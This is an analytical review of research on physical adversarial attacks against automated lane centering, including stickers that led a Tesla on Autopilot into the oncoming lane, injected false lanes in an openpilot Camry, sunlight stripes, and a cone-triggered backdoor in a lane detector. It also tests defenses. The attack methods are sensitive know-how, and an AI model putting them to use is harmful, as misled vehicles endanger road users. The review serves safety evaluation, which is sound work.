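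Running the attacks on the vehicle's own computer showed that one digital attack slowed image processing, an effect that a test on recorded images would miss. The attack repeatedly adjusted the pixels of camera images during the drive, which increased the processing time per image by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The car's mean steering departure was 0.419, but some of that may have come from steering on old images. The projector attack added no processing, so delay cannot explain its effect.

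*Beyond Crash* (2026) also tested an attack on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, but displayed the patches on a vehicle driving ahead instead of on the road. That vehicle changes the patches as it drives, to lead the car behind it along a route the attacker chose. In the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. This success rate does not show how well attacks with road markings would work, because a moving display can keep correcting the victim's course and a fixed patch cannot.

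Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary shadows and road damage using small vehicles, a two-wheeled JetBot and a LIMO PRO, which steers its front wheels like a car. They drove them on tabletop model roads that copied the layouts of their simulated routes. Overhead lamps cast the shadows, and textured patches on the surface represented damage. The lane detector LaneATT had an average accuracy of 71.1% on the simulated routes and 69.6% on the model roads. Dolphins, a driving model that answers questions about images, scored 72.8% and 71.4%.

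The researchers believe these close results confirm that they reproduced the scenes faithfully. But averages can be close even when the results for individual routes differ. LaneATT's accuracy was also a poor predictor of driving performance in the earlier tests with a drawn lane line.

In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) collected 796 images with a JetBot, a small robot, on a physical track, then used an image generator to add fog, rain, lens faults and other problems. They scored a lane-following network on the altered images but did not drive the JetBot in any of these conditions. The network's root-mean-square error rose by 99% in the worst case, a light fog.

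That increase is hard to reconcile with the other main measure, *R*², which is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the network's predictions account for. *R*² fell only from about 0.85 to 0.755. If the typical error had doubled on the same set of answers, the unexplained share would have quadrupled from 15% to about 60%, and *R*² would have dropped to about 0.4. The foggy images probably came from a more varied mix of track positions than the clear ones, so fog probably did not cause all of the increase.

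## What did the Tesla Autopilot tests show?

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of a production car on a real road with stickers on its surface. The scaled-road tests used printed patterns and real light, but no full-size car. The production car was a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 system, and Autosteer is its lane-centering function.

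Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) continued the work in *Too Good to Be Safe*, using the same model of car with the same hardware and software versions. Five of the eight researchers were at Keen Security Lab, so their study is not an independent check of the first one.

### Inside the Autopilot computer

Autopilot's code is not public, but the Tencent researchers used a security flaw to take full control of the computer that runs it. Tesla fixed that flaw in version 2018.24, so the software the researchers tested was already out of date when their white paper appeared in March 2019.

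In this version, a single large neural network detected lanes and did many other jobs. It received camera images of 1280 by 960 pixels, and one of its outputs was a lane image, a grid of 640 by 416 values that gave the network's confidence that each spot belonged to a lane line. Other code joined the likely spots into lines, discarded lines that seemed false, and added the rest to a map of the car's surroundings, which the steering controller used.

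Because the researchers controlled the computer, they could replace a camera image just before it reached the network and copy the lane image the network produced. This amounts to frame replay on the car's own hardware, so it measures only what the network detects.

An attacker would need this access only to design the markings, and could get it by buying a Tesla. They work without any access to the victim's car. But neither study reports a test on a second Tesla, so the claim that the markings would mislead other cars depends on those cars having the same software.

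### Hiding a real line, creating a false one

The Tencent researchers first tried to stop Autopilot from detecting a real lane line. In camera images, heavy noise over the left line removed it from the network's output, but lighter noise had almost no effect. On the road, patches around a line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version that worked. They concluded that it would be difficult to use unobtrusive markings to disable lane detection in a moving Tesla.

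The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. If so, the network might also accept marks that only resembled pieces of a line. They added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it and had no access to Tesla's training data.

In the road test, researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car cross with Autosteer on. It drove into the oncoming lane. The lab does not report the car's speed, how far it moved sideways, or how many attempts they made. Some news coverage, such as Schrader's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* (2019), mentions red stickers as well as white ones, probably because a diagram in the white paper shows the stickers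 as red dashes.

### Searching for the faintest marking

Jing and colleagues first used a computer search to find a faint marking that produced a strong false lane in camera images, then put a corresponding marking on the ground. They described each marking by its real-world dimensions and position, and used a model of the camera to draw it into the image, so that they could reproduce it on a road.

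The search gave each marking a score:

$$V_{\text{marking}} = N\,\Delta G, \qquad V_{\text{lane}} = \sum_{p} G_p, \qquad S = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}}{V_{\text{marking}}}$$

*N* is the number of pixels in the marking and Δ*G* is how much brighter the marking makes each of them. *G<sub>p</sub>* is the network's confidence at pixel *p* of the false lane, and the sum runs over all of that lane's pixels. If a marking adds half as much brightness but produces the same false lane, the score *S* doubles.

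This is a crude measure of what a driver would notice. It counts pixels in the car's camera image rather than the driver's view. It also doesn't account for the background, even though the same increase in brightness stands out more on a dark, even surface than on a bright, patchy one. Because *S* is a ratio, a weak false lane from an extremely faint marking can score higher than a strong false lane from a slightly brighter marking, even if only the strong false lane would affect the steering.

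The car's computer had to process each candidate. In similar tests on Tesla's automatic wipers, the Tencent researchers found that this took at least a second per image, so a search that needs fewer tries saves a lot of time. Jing and colleagues compared five methods. They called a method greedy if it always moves toward higher scores, and cooperative if it passes information between candidates.

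| Search method | Greedy? | Cooperative? |
|---|---|---|
| Beetle antennae search | Yes | No |
| Particle swarm optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Beetle swarm optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial bee colony | No | Yes |
| Simulated annealing | No | No |

All five methods found markings that produced a false lane. Particle swarm optimization found the highest-scoring marking, and its ten best markings also had the highest average score. It moves many candidate markings at once, shifting each toward both the best marking that candidate has found and the best that any candidate has found. Only artificial bee colony converged sooner than particle swarm optimization, but its scores were much lower.

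The comparison used a single camera image, so the ranking might differ on other roads. The choice of method seems to matter less than the scene. When the researchers ran particle swarm optimization on five images, the best score for each image varied by a factor of more than five.

| Image | Ground | Light | Distracting objects in view | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Bright | No | 579 |
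| 2 | Clean | Bright | Yes | 177 |
| 3 | Clean | Dark | Yes | 315 |
| 4 | Clean | Dark | No | 563 |
| 5 | Dirty | Bright | Yes | 108 |

Jing and colleagues attribute the high scores for images 1 and 4 to clean ground. But they also describe the ground in images 2 and 3 as clean, and those images scored far lower. Whether an image contains distracting objects matches the scores better, since the two images without them scored highest, but five images are too few to be sure.

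### Driving toward the stickers

In the second stage, the researchers put white stickers on the ground and drove toward them, recording 60 lane images as the distance fell from 15 m to 3 m. They varied the number of stickers, their angle and the light, and plotted how strong the false lane was at each distance.

A person apparently drove the car, so the test was open-loop, but it used a real marking, a real road and a moving car. With the most effective marking, the false lane was present for the whole approach, which is better evidence of a lasting error than the tripod test of the dirty road patch. At 40 km/h, a car covers those 12 m in about 1.1 seconds.

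The false lane appeared in both bright and dark surroundings, and with two stickers it was stronger in the dark for most of the approach. The researchers do not say how fast they drove or whether they repeated any approach, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

Jing and colleagues also could not control a sticker's brightness precisely on a real road, so they used white stickers, which are much brighter than the ground. These stickers largely lacked the faintness that the search was designed to produce, so the score does not describe them. Jing and colleagues considered the stickers very hard to notice from the driver's seat, but they did not ask any drivers whether they noticed them.

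### Across the intersection

In the final test, the car crossed an intersection with Autosteer on and nobody touching the controls. The researchers recorded both the lane image and the car's movement, so the error can be traced from the network to the wheels.

Before the intersection, the network correctly detected the road's center line as the left edge of the car's lane. It then detected the stickers as a lane line, and the car began to swerve left along it. Past the intersection, the network detected the real center line again, but as the right edge of the lane. The car ended up 5.1 m off course, in the oncoming lane, and kept going.

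The stickers had to mislead the car only until it reached the far side. After that, accurate detection of the real markings kept it in the wrong lane. In the replay tests with openpilot, by contrast, a car could recover from a short patch if it passed the end while its own lane was still the nearest one.

Jing and colleagues describe one filmed crossing and don't say how many attempts they made, so the test shows that the error was possible but not how often it would occur. This may be the same drive the white paper describes, since the car, software and maneuver match. Neither account includes a run across the same intersection without the stickers. The stickers very probably caused the swerve, because it began when the false lane appeared, but a run without them would have shown how straight this version of Autosteer normally drove where there were no lines.

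The Tencent Keen Security Lab researchers also concluded from the lane crossing that Autopilot based its driving decisions only on lanes detected by camera, but their test doesn't establish this. They treated the steering controller as a black box and don't mention any oncoming vehicle. Autopilot might have braked or steered differently if its radar or cameras had detected a car in the way.

### Could a driver have stopped it?

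Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings. It said this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the reply with its findings. The "primary vulnerability" that Tesla said it had fixed was a separate attack, in which the researchers broke into the car's computer and steered the car with a gamepad. The Register (2019) reported that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane problem.

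Some of Tesla's public responses were dismissive, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their own results, the company confirmed that the markings could change the car's behavior and repeated that drivers must pay attention. It did not mention a plan to fix this.

Whether a driver could easily have taken over depends on how long the swerve lasted. Jing and colleagues give 0.918 seconds, shorter than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds they cite as a driver's reaction time to unexpected events. But they don't seem to have timed the swerve. At 40 km/h, a car travels 10.2 m in 0.918 seconds, twice the 5.1 m deviation, so they probably assumed that the car went in a straight line at 30 degrees to the road.

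A car cannot change direction that abruptly. To move 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds, a car driving straight ahead would have to accelerate sideways at 12 m/s² or more at some point, which is more than ordinary tires can provide. The table gives rough estimates of more realistic times, assuming the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate for the first half of the move and straightens out at the same rate in the second half.

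| Sideways acceleration | Time to move 5.1 m and straighten out | Deviation after 1.35 s | Deviation after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (the example limit under ISO 11270) | 2.6 s | 2.7 m | 5.1 m |
| 1 m/s² (a gentle swerve) | 4.5 s | 0.9 m | 3.1 m |

A driver who needs the usual 2.5 seconds to react would therefore start to act only after the car had moved far over, even in the gentle swerve. One who reacts in 1.35 seconds could probably limit a gentle swerve, but would have little chance of limiting a sharp one. So the published time is too short, but the researchers' doubt that a driver could react in time is reasonable. They could settle the matter by counting the frames in their video.

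These estimates leave out what a driver can do in advance. An attentive driver may have both hands on the wheel at an intersection and feel it turn. Neither study measured this, because neither put an unsuspecting driver in the car. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* similarly criticizes earlier attack research in general for largely overlooking driver intervention and emergency braking.

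Tesla was right that the scene was artificial. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems, similarly compared the stickers to a booby trap and said they did not reveal a bug. It is hard to hold a carmaker responsible for every way someone might sabotage a road.

But the fact that someone placed the stickers does not explain why the car followed them. Schrader points out that strange markings are common in construction zones, and the network had no information about who had made a mark or why. The Tencent researchers also argued, more narrowly, that a car driving on ordinary two-way roads should recognize an oncoming lane and ignore a line that leads into it. Tesla's reply does not address this criticism.

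### Roads with real lane lines

A stronger objection is that the researchers tested the false lane at an intersection, where there were no real lane lines to conflict with the stickers. The computer search had the same limitation. In all five camera images, the network had detected no lane on the side where the researchers then added the marking.

The tests therefore show that this version of Autopilot could accept a false lane where there was no real one. They do not show that it would abandon a real lane, which would be a much stronger result. Jing and colleagues could not hide a lane line unobtrusively, which suggests that making Autopilot abandon a real lane would have been harder. They left tests of markings on or over real lane lines to future work. On recorded roads with real lines, a drawn white line took openpilot out of its lane in at most about half of the scenarios.

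The attack is still realistic, although the objection means it would work in fewer places. Many intersections have no lane lines, and Autosteer stayed on through this one at about 40 km/h. If Autosteer was not designed for such places, it could have warned the driver or switched itself off.

### Lanes made of light

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed that Autopilot could react to projected images as if they were real objects. They tested a Tesla Model X with hardware versions 2.5 and 3. In one experiment, they projected false lane lines that veered toward the oncoming lane, and the car deviated toward that lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*.

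This supports the sticker result with a different Tesla model and research group. But the lane test was a small part of the project, which dealt mainly with projected pedestrians and road signs. Nassi and colleagues' summary gives no speed, deviation or number of trials for the lane test. The lines also had to be visible against the road. Jing and colleagues object that the projections work only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice them.

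In the project's best-known result, Nassi and colleagues made Autopilot stop the car by showing a stop sign on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. A fake lane shown that briefly would have little effect, because even at a constant sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would drift only about 2 cm. A projected lane has to stay in view much longer, which also gives the driver more time to notice it.

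The explanation for the phantom pedestrians doesn't apply to lanes either. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla preferred to brake for anything the camera detected, even if radar and ultrasonic sensors found nothing there. Those sensors could in principle expose a projected pedestrian, because it has no body. They would detect neither a painted lane line nor a projected one, because both are flat, so the camera has to distinguish paint from light by itself.

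Nassi and colleagues also tested the Mobileye 630, another company's closed driver-assistance system, which issued false notifications when they projected road signs. Because these results concern signs and warnings, they do not show whether cars of other makes would follow a false lane.

### Newer Tesla software

The sticker results come from software version 2018.6.1, and the projection results come from Teslas that were on the road by 2020. These tests cannot show how a Tesla with current software would respond, or whether that software still uses a separate lane output to steer.

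The researchers could read Autopilot's lane output separately and compare it with the car's movement, although even in 2018 no network was dedicated to producing it. If later software still steers by a separate lane output, testers could repeat both stages of Jing and colleagues' study. If it instead computes the path directly from camera images, as the newer openpilot does, a search for markings that produce a false lane could miss markings that affect the steering.

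A new test could avoid this problem by measuring the car's path. On a closed course, testers could drive through the same unmarked intersection many times, with and without stickers, then repeat the drives on a stretch with real lane lines. A camera above the road or a precise satellite receiver could record where the car went, so testers would not need to break into the car's computer.

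## What happened in trials with openpilot-equipped cars?

Openpilot's code is public, so researchers can change it without first breaking into the car's computer, which the Tencent researchers had to do with Autopilot. At least two groups have tried an attack in a full-size car that openpilot was steering. Sato and colleagues fed false lane lines into the software of a 2019 Toyota Camry, and the car hit cardboard. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, a 2022 Honda Civic drove toward stripes of real sunlight and also hit cardboard.

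| | Toyota Camry | Honda Civic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false lane | Lane lines recorded in a simulator | Two stripes of sunlight on the ground |
| Place | Dead-end road open to traffic | Private area laid out like a street |
| Speed | About 28 mph | Not reported |
| Runs with the attack | 10, all of which hit the boxes | One described, which hit the barriers |
| Runs without the attack | 10, none of which touched the boxes | None reported |
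| Behavior of warnings and emergency braking | Reported | Not reported |

### False lane lines in a real Camry

In the Camry, openpilot handled lane centering, lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, while Toyota's own systems handled forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB). The researchers chose a rarely used road that drivers enter only to turn around. They put cardboard boxes just outside the lane to stand in for a barrier or an oncoming vehicle. They drove at about 28 mph (12.5 m/s), the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage on that car.

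The researchers tested the real car without putting a patch on the road. They changed openpilot's code to replace the lane detector's live output with a sequence recorded in the LGSVL simulator, where a simulated car had encountered a simulated patch at the same speed. The rest of openpilot worked as usual and steered the real car using the false lane lines.

The Camry hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in the 10 runs without the attack. With only 10 attacked runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but the injected lines almost certainly caused the collisions.

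All ten trials apparently used the same recording, so they were repeats of one attack. The collisions still differed, which Sato and colleagues attribute to randomness in the car's control and small differences in when openpilot engaged and when the attack began. There was little such variation in the simulator, where the largest deviation in the highway runs had a standard deviation of only 5 mm.

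Sato and colleagues don't report how far the Camry moved sideways or how long it took. By the earlier estimate, a car at this speed would drift 0.285 m in 1.0 second and 0.735 m in 1.4 seconds. Both times are longer than on a highway but well within the driver's 2.5-second reaction time.

### What trace injection leaves out

The Camry trial tested whether wrong lane lines lead to a collision. Sato and colleagues used only their 1:12 model road, with a camera on a tripod, to test whether a printed patch produces wrong lane lines. The two tests don't quite cover the whole attack, from patch to collision, because the lines injected into the Camry came from rendered images rather than from the printed patch.

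They cite the minimum engagement speed, the lack of a private track, and the need to block the road while laying a patch and cleaning it up. In *WIP*, a workshop report on the same trial, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) add that trace injection is common practice in testing physical attacks on computer-controlled machines.

The Camry received a recording of the lane lines that a simulated car had detected on its own path, and if the two cars' paths differed, nothing corrected the mismatch. A live detector might have found the real lines again as the Camry drifted, so the trial can't show whether the car would have recovered. Using a recording may not have changed the outcome, though, because the detector was live in the simulator runs and those also ended in collisions every time.

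The control runs could also have been stronger. As far as the two accounts show, they used the live lane detector, so they lacked both the false lane lines and the injection itself. A better control would inject lane lines recorded in the simulator without a patch. If the Camry stayed in its lane with those, the researchers could rule out an ordinary mismatch between the simulated and real roads as the reason it moved toward the boxes in the attacked runs.

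The workshop report does not include the version of openpilot used in the car. The higher-speed simulator tests used version 0.6.6, so the Camry result applies to software of about that age.

### Why the warnings didn't help

Openpilot's lane departure warning never sounded. It uses the same detected lane lines as the steering, so it couldn't catch the error when the attack made those lines false. Based on the false lines, the car appeared to be correcting its position in the lane when it was actually leaving the lane.

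Lane indicators in production cars also miss problems in ordinary driving. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers, all with lane keeping assist. They compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate vision system viewing the same road and with the driver's steering. Because nobody could say for certain when the markings were hard to detect, they estimated this statistically from how the three signals agreed. By their estimate, the dashboard showed a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect.

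That method assumes the three signals make their errors independently. If glare misled both vision systems at once, the true figure could be lower than 47%. An attack may also be harder to flag than a worn line, because a worn line tends to lower a detector's confidence, while a convincing false line can leave it high. If the dashboard then shows a detected lane, it correctly reflects the software's output.

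In the Camry, adaptive cruise control did nothing because it detected no vehicle ahead. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the collision, or about 5.8 m from the boxes at 28 mph. Sato and colleagues don't say whether these were the five runs that ended in frontal collisions, though that would be the natural explanation.

A driver who waited for that warning could not have prevented the collision. The workshop report also discusses whether a driver might have become wary of a real patch earlier. A driver needs 0.75 seconds of the usual 2.5-second reaction time just to act, so if the attack moves the car out of its lane in 1 second, only 0.25 seconds are left to perceive the hazard. Sato and colleagues conclude that noticing the patch from a distance would make only a minor difference.

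By the same figures, however, a driver who already distrusts the patch might need almost no time to recognize the problem and could start to act after about 0.75 seconds, before the car had left its lane. The survey suggests that few drivers would be this suspicious. At 2.5 seconds or more before the car left its lane, fewer than 20% of participants chose to take over, even with the most visible patch. For the two fainter patches, the share was similar to that for a patch with no pattern.

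Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their online participants may not represent ordinary drivers. They accepted only people who would leave the software in control on a clean road. That makes sense for studying an attack on people who use lane centering, but it probably lowers the take-over rate.

### Cardboard and emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not activate in any of the 10 attacked runs. This is the hardest result of the trial to interpret.

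Sato and colleagues checked the owner's manual and suggest that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. The position of the boxes probably mattered too. They stood beside the lane, and a system that braked for everything there would brake for every parked car. The boxes were not in the car's path until it had begun to turn, and by the earlier estimate, a car at 28 mph has turned only about 7 degrees by the time it has drifted 0.735 m.

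The average warning came too late for braking to prevent the collision. Braking at 8 m/s² from that moment would have slowed the car from 12.5 to about 8 m/s over the remaining 5.8 m before it hit the boxes. That would have removed more than half of its kinetic energy, which could matter a great deal to the people inside.

Simulated emergency braking can react much earlier than the real Camry did. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, the braking model uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The model starts braking when this time falls below *v*/3.8 seconds and brakes fully below *v*/9.8 seconds, where *v* is the car's speed in meters per second. At the Camry's speed, these thresholds are 3.3 and 1.3 seconds, and the model would have braked fully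 before the real car gave its warning. Because the calculation requires a vehicle ahead, the model may not suit tests in which a car veers toward something beside its lane.

According to the same study, some cars may switch AEB off while driver assistance is on. In others, AEB may rely on the camera predictions that the attack corrupts, or it may have separate sensors. The Camry's result is therefore weak evidence of how another car would behave.

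Another possible explanation is that the obstacle was made of cardboard. Many AEB systems use radar, which gets a much weaker echo from a cardboard box than from a metal truck. Software that looks for vehicles and pedestrians may also ignore a box in the camera image. The Camry gave five warnings, so it detected something in at least those runs, but it might have detected a truck sooner.

The workshop report acknowledges that the boxes were smaller than the objects in the crash tests it cites as precedents. It argues that they could still damage a car if an attacker put heavy weights in them. This is a reasonable point about the harm a collision could do, but it doesn't show whether the car would have braked for a real vehicle.

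The researchers could have learned a lot more by also driving the Camry straight toward the same boxes, with no injected lines and a driver ready to brake or steer away, and recording whether AEB acted. If it ignored the boxes even then, its 10 failures were probably due to the cardboard rather than the attack. If it braked, the angle of approach would be the more likely explanation. A soft dummy car that resembles a real one to both radar and cameras would be a better obstacle for the attack trials.

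### Real sunlight and a very narrow lane

Unlike the Camry trial, the Civic trial put a real pattern in front of a moving car with a live lane detector. The Civic carried a Comma 3X running openpilot 0.9.5. The researchers marked two lane lines on the ground in a private area and used a panel with two openings to cast bright stripes there. They were recreating the scenario in which the simulated car had veered toward the roadside and hit a bus station.

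Openpilot detected the real lines at first, but then misidentified the left stripe as a lane line and placed the lane between that stripe and one of the real lines. Farther along, it misidentified the second stripe too, and steered between the two stripes into the cardboard barriers. This is direct evidence that sunlight can mislead openpilot 0.9.5 in a real car, with the camera's automatic exposure and no simulated light.

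It is much weaker evidence that the attack would work on an ordinary street. The lane lines were only 1.6 m apart, although the study describes the lane's dimensions as standard. A 2022 Civic is about 1.8 m wide without its mirrors. By the usual formula, the distance it had to move to touch a line was

$$d = \frac{1.6 - 1.8}{2} = -0.1\ \text{m}$$

The negative result means the car was already over both lines before the attack began. Openpilot is meant for lanes about twice as wide, and it might have driven badly in this lane even without the stripes.

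The lines were also only 20 m long, so the missing speed matters. The table gives rough estimates for a car that steers at the full rate openpilot 0.7.0 allows. The Civic's limits may have been different.

| Speed | Time to cover 20 m | Time to drift 0.735 m | Distance covered during that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 s | 2.7 s | 12 m |
| 28 mph | 1.6 s | 1.4 s | 17 m |
| 45 mph | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 20 m |

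A slow car can drift a long way within 20 m, but its driver has time to stop it, since at 10 mph the drift takes longer than the usual 2.5-second limit. A fast car leaves the driver too little time but uses up the whole lane. Without knowing the Civic's speed, we can't tell whether an attentive driver could have prevented its collision.

The length of the stripes is uncertain too. The researchers calculated the length of the panel's shadow from the sun's position, about 18.5 m, and treated the stripes as equally long. But their formula includes the distance by which the panel's height shifts the shadow along the ground, which does not lengthen the stripes. Because the sun's rays are nearly parallel, an opening in a level panel casts a patch of light of about the same size on level ground. The panel was 12.5 m long and 1.2 m wide, so if it was level, the stripes were at most about 12.5 m long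 and the false lane between them was less than 1.2 m wide.

The result is surprising at either length, because stripes of 20 m or less never took the car off course in the simulated version of this scenario. That was true at all five speeds, whichever of the study's two sets of lengths is correct. The simulator may have understated the attack's effect. Alternatively, the narrow lane may have made the real car easier to mislead, or the barriers may have been closer to its path than the simulated bus station was.

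A run without the stripes would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers describe only one drive and don't report such a run or how many attempts they made. This control is unusually easy with sunlight, since they could have left everything in place and repeated the drive under a cloud or after the sun had moved.

### Safety, law and access

The researchers had good reasons for most of these limits. Sato and colleagues used a road that other people could enter, so they set out the boxes only when no other vehicle was in sight at the entrance and removed them right after the Camry passed. The team that ran the Civic trial ruled out uncontrolled tests on public roads and says that safety concerns and permission restrictions limited its tests. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* used only simulation because road tests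 are slow and expensive, and testing an attack meant to cause a crash would endanger people and cars.

These precautions can bias the results in either direction. A low speed weakens the attack because, with the same steering over the same time, a car at 28 mph drifts less than a fifth as far as one at 65 mph. Soft obstacles may make emergency braking look worse than it is. A short lane in a private area gives the detector fewer ordinary lane lines to follow. A researcher who knows what is about to happen can't show how an unsuspecting driver would react.

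The law affects some attacks more than others. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides lane detection attacks into those that place objects on the road, such as patches or stickers, and those that cast patterns on it, such as projected lanes or shadows. To test a patch, researchers need a road they are allowed to block and alter. Light leaves nothing on the road to remove, but the car still needs a safe place to go when it leaves its lane, and researchers testing with sunlight have to wait for the right weather and time of day.

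Some recent tests used real roads without letting the lane detector steer. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) covers a backdoor, an error that an attacker plants in a detector through its training data and later triggers with an ordinary object, in this case a traffic cone. The researchers tested the detector on 100 separate images with real cones, taken by day and by night in four closed-road environments, and the attack succeeded in 57% of them.

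In other trials, the software drove, but the vehicles were small. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their robots finished a route without a collision. In the physical test in *Beyond Crash*, patches shown on a phone screen steered a small car left, then right, then straight ahead. The car completed the sequence in both test environments.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a trial that could serve as a model for testing lane attacks, although it concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers used mirrors to mislead a vehicle running the self-driving software Autoware. First, a safety driver followed precise approach paths while the software only recorded what it detected. Then the software drove, and the researchers logged its detections and its throttle, brake and steering commands.

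The first stage would suit the dirty road patch well. A person would drive over a printed patch while openpilot, without steering, recorded the lane lines it detected. Openpilot would not have to engage, so the Camry's minimum speed would no longer be an obstacle. The researchers would still need a place to lay the patch, but they could compare the recorded lines with those they had injected.

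## How have defenses been tested?

In the Camry trial, the car's ordinary warnings and emergency braking prevented none of the 10 collisions. Researchers have also tested defenses designed specifically for attacks or misleading road patterns. A brief search found no published tests of these defenses in a full-size car, though it may have missed some.

| Defense | Tested by | Setting | Did the defense affect the car's motion? | Was normal driving tested with the defense on? |
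|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image filters | Sato and colleagues | Motion-model replay | Yes, the computed motion | Yes |
| Four image filters and lane tracking | *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | Edited images | No | No |
| Retrained lane detectors | Zhang and colleagues | Dataset images | No | No, only images |
| Attack alarm | Sahu and colleagues | Recorded CARLA images | No | No, only images |
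| Planner that allows for uncertainty | *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* | Recorded images with a motion model, then the LGSVL simulator | Yes | Yes |

### Filters in motion-model replay

An image filter alters each camera image before the lane detector receives it. Ideally, it destroys the attack pattern and leaves the real lane lines usable. Sato and colleagues chose five filters that work without retraining the detector:

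- JPEG compression, at six quality settings from 50 down to 1.
- Bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer shades of each color, from 7 bits per color channel down to 2.
- Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a small random amount.
- Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of a square around it, from 5 to 20 pixels wide.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and then rebuilds it, in four versions.

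Each filter was tested in the same replay scenarios as the original attack. The tests measured how often the attack succeeded with the filter on, and how often the car stayed in its lane with the filter on and no patch on the road. Every filter reduced the attack's success rate at some setting, but made normal driving worse. At settings that kept the car in its lane in every normal drive, 99 to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

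Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because they were designed for pixel changes too faint for people to see, while the dirty road patch is large and visible. A filter strong enough to remove visible marks from a road is also likely to damage the lane lines.

This test measured the effect on driving directly because the filtered images controlled the steering. The negative result is also convincing because the researchers apparently did not redesign the patches to get past the filters, and an attacker who did would probably have done at least as well.

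The check on normal driving was less demanding than a score of 100% suggests. The 40 clips contain at most 400 seconds of driving. If something never happens in *n* seconds, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per second. A filter that passed could therefore still make the car leave its lane about once every two minutes. The check also doesn't measure how much the car wanders within its lane.

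### Filters and tracking on single images

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tests four of the same filters, leaving out the autoencoder, and adds lane tracking with a Kalman filter. The tracker uses earlier images to predict where a line should be, then adjusts the prediction using the new detection. The researchers used only images in which a bright stripe had already produced a false line, and counted how often each defense removed the false line.

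| Defense | False lines removed |
|---|---|
| Kalman-filter tracking | 58.5% to 68.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 1 | About 39% to 45% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 or higher | Typically under 25% |
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 or 5 bits | About 10% to 12% for two detectors, up to 18% for CLRerNet |
| Gaussian noise or median blurring | Close to 0% |

The researchers did not measure how the filters affect normal driving, though they expect the harshest JPEG setting to harm it. A useless filter could also score well, because they counted a filter as successful if the stripe no longer produced a false line, even if the detector also missed the real lines. A filter that turned the whole image black would score 100%. They also excluded images in which the attack had failed, so they could not count any new false lines that a filter created there.

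Kalman-filter tracking did best, but it may only delay the effect of a lasting detection error. If a tracker moves its estimate 20% of the way toward each new detection, a single false detection has little effect, but 15 in a row move the estimate 96% of the way to the false line. At 20 images a second, that takes 0.75 seconds. A tracker can instead reject detections far from its prediction, but a lane that appears to bend gradually might pass this check. Tracking also slows the return to the real line once the detector finds it again.

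The dirty road patch worked against Openpilot 0.7.0 even though its lane detector carried information from one image to the next. A lane tracker therefore needs to be tested over a car's whole approach to a pattern.

### Retrained detectors

Zhang and colleagues tried to make lane detectors less sensitive to shadows, reflections and other natural illusions by changing their training images. They selected images on which a detector scored below average, then used a map of the network's attention to find areas where the map did not match the true lane lines. They pasted these areas into other training images so that the detector would learn to find lanes despite similar distractions.

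The method raised the accuracy of LaneATT and UltraFast on images with illusions by an average of 4.23%. Other training methods, including adversarial training, raised it by an average of 1.24%. The illusions had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by 5.32 and 4.44 percentage points, so if the 4.23% gain is also in percentage points, it made up for most of the loss.

Some of the gain may be a general improvement rather than resistance to illusions. A related method for driving models that combine images and language raised their scores on scenes with illusions by 3.82%. The illusions had lowered the scores of the two models tested, DriveLM and Dolphins, by only 2.38 and 1.39 points, so the defended models did better on scenes with illusions than the originals did on clean ones, which resistance to illusions alone cannot explain.

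The 4.23% gain was measured on images rather than in driving tests. Zhang and colleagues describe their closed-loop simulations as tests of openpilot and LMDrive, and don't mention the retrained detectors. Since openpilot has its own lane detector, those simulations don't show whether a retrained LaneATT or UltraFast would keep a car in its lane. The illusions were also natural ones, and an attacker could look for a pattern that still misleads the retrained detector.

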